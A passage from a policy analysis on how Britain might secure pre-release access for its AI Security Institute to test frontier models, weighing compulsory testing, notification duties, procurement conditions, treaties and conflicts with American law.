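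Experience in the United States suggests that companies can keep cooperating with a testing institute that has close ties to enforcement. CAISI is part of the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June, and Anthropic still agreed to coordinate with the government on later ones. But the company had little choice, so this is better evidence about whether testing continues than about how frank the engineers are.

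Separating two kinds of test could protect frankness. AISI could keep doing confidential research with companies and report from it only when it found a serious danger. The regulator could order a formal test when a company refused access or disputed a finding, and could hire private evaluators if it didn't want to use AISI. This would duplicate some work, and companies would still have to trust AISI to use the serious-danger exception sparingly.

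A testing body's independence from ministers matters more once testing is compulsory, because a company can walk away from a voluntary tester that it considers politically directed but not from a compulsory one. CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office, covered in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), would then be harder to accept. The Tony Blair Institute argues that an earlier British body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

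### When another government forbids it

A British law would probably have secured early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Parliament could make such access a condition of selling a model in Britain. That condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which was offered only to American organisations. Article 92 of the EU AI Act has the same weakness if a company keeps a model out of the EU.

Parliament could go further and demand access to any model whose developer sells another product in Britain. It would then be threatening to ban Claude or ChatGPT because the developer had withheld a different model. Carrying out that threat would deprive businesses of tools they use every day, and the government of models it wants for finding flaws in its own systems.

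A legal right to access might also fail if it conflicted with American law. If American law forbade a company to share a model and British law required it, the company would have to break one of the laws or leave one of the markets. An American company would almost certainly give up the British market first. The export directive of June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can impose such a ban. The EU has more leverage because its market is larger, but companies threatened with EU fines would face the same conflict.

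Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because Britain can regulate its work in London, though not its American parent. A statutory right therefore works well when a company doesn't want to share a model, but poorly when it isn't allowed to.

American legislation could help a little. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. They could presumably still use them for other reasons, such as keeping an advantage over foreign governments, and the bill gives allied institutes no right to access. But its definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly for evaluation, so sending one to AISI wouldn't trigger the duties that come with a launch.

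### Between goodwill and compulsion

The least burdensome middle option is a duty to notify and explain. Some weeks before a launch, a developer would tell AISI what was coming and which version it could test. If the developer refused access or granted it late, it would have to publish the reason after launch. The FRONTIER Act has a related rule that requires verifiers to report limits on their access.

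Such a duty would mean the public no longer had to rely on newspapers to learn of a gap, though it would not by itself lead to more testing. It would also show whether a company had refused access or was acting on a government's request, unless the request itself was secret. Companies could avoid explaining themselves with a phrase such as "security reasons", so the law would need to require specifics and let AISI publish a reply.

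OpenAI has proposed a stronger requirement for the United States, under which CAISI would have to test frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the plan, points out that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If six developers each released a model every two months and a proper test took four weeks, CAISI would have to run 36 tests a year. One team could do 13, so CAISI would need three teams working almost without a break. On its present budget it would probably miss many deadlines, and developers could then release those models untested.

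Such a plan would still suit Britain fairly well. AISI has more staff and money than CAISI, and without a veto it would remain closer to the technical partner that the Tony Blair Institute wants. The deadline would also address the companies' old complaint that nobody would tell them how long a test might take.

Governments could instead make access a condition of public contracts. That would need no new regulator, and an American state could probably still do it if the FRONTIER Act passed, because the bill does not restrict state purchasing. But the condition would influence only companies that want the contracts, so a developer that publishes open weights and sells nothing to the government could ignore it. Governments also have less bargaining power when ministers are in a hurry to use the same models to protect hospitals and tax systems.

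None of these measures binds the US government, so the committee also considered treaties. It asked ministers to publish within three months their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, including cooperation on access to models, and to assess the options for a multilateral convention. It added that negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

A new agreement between Britain and the United States would address the September request most directly. The existing agreement on shared access didn't prevent that request, but a stronger one could set a maximum length for any American head start, let AISI begin its tests automatically when it ended, and require notice before either side suspended sharing. The United States would give up some of its freedom to decide model by model, so Britain would have to offer something in return. The most obvious offer is AISI's findings, which are much less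 useful to the Americans if AISI can't access the latest models.
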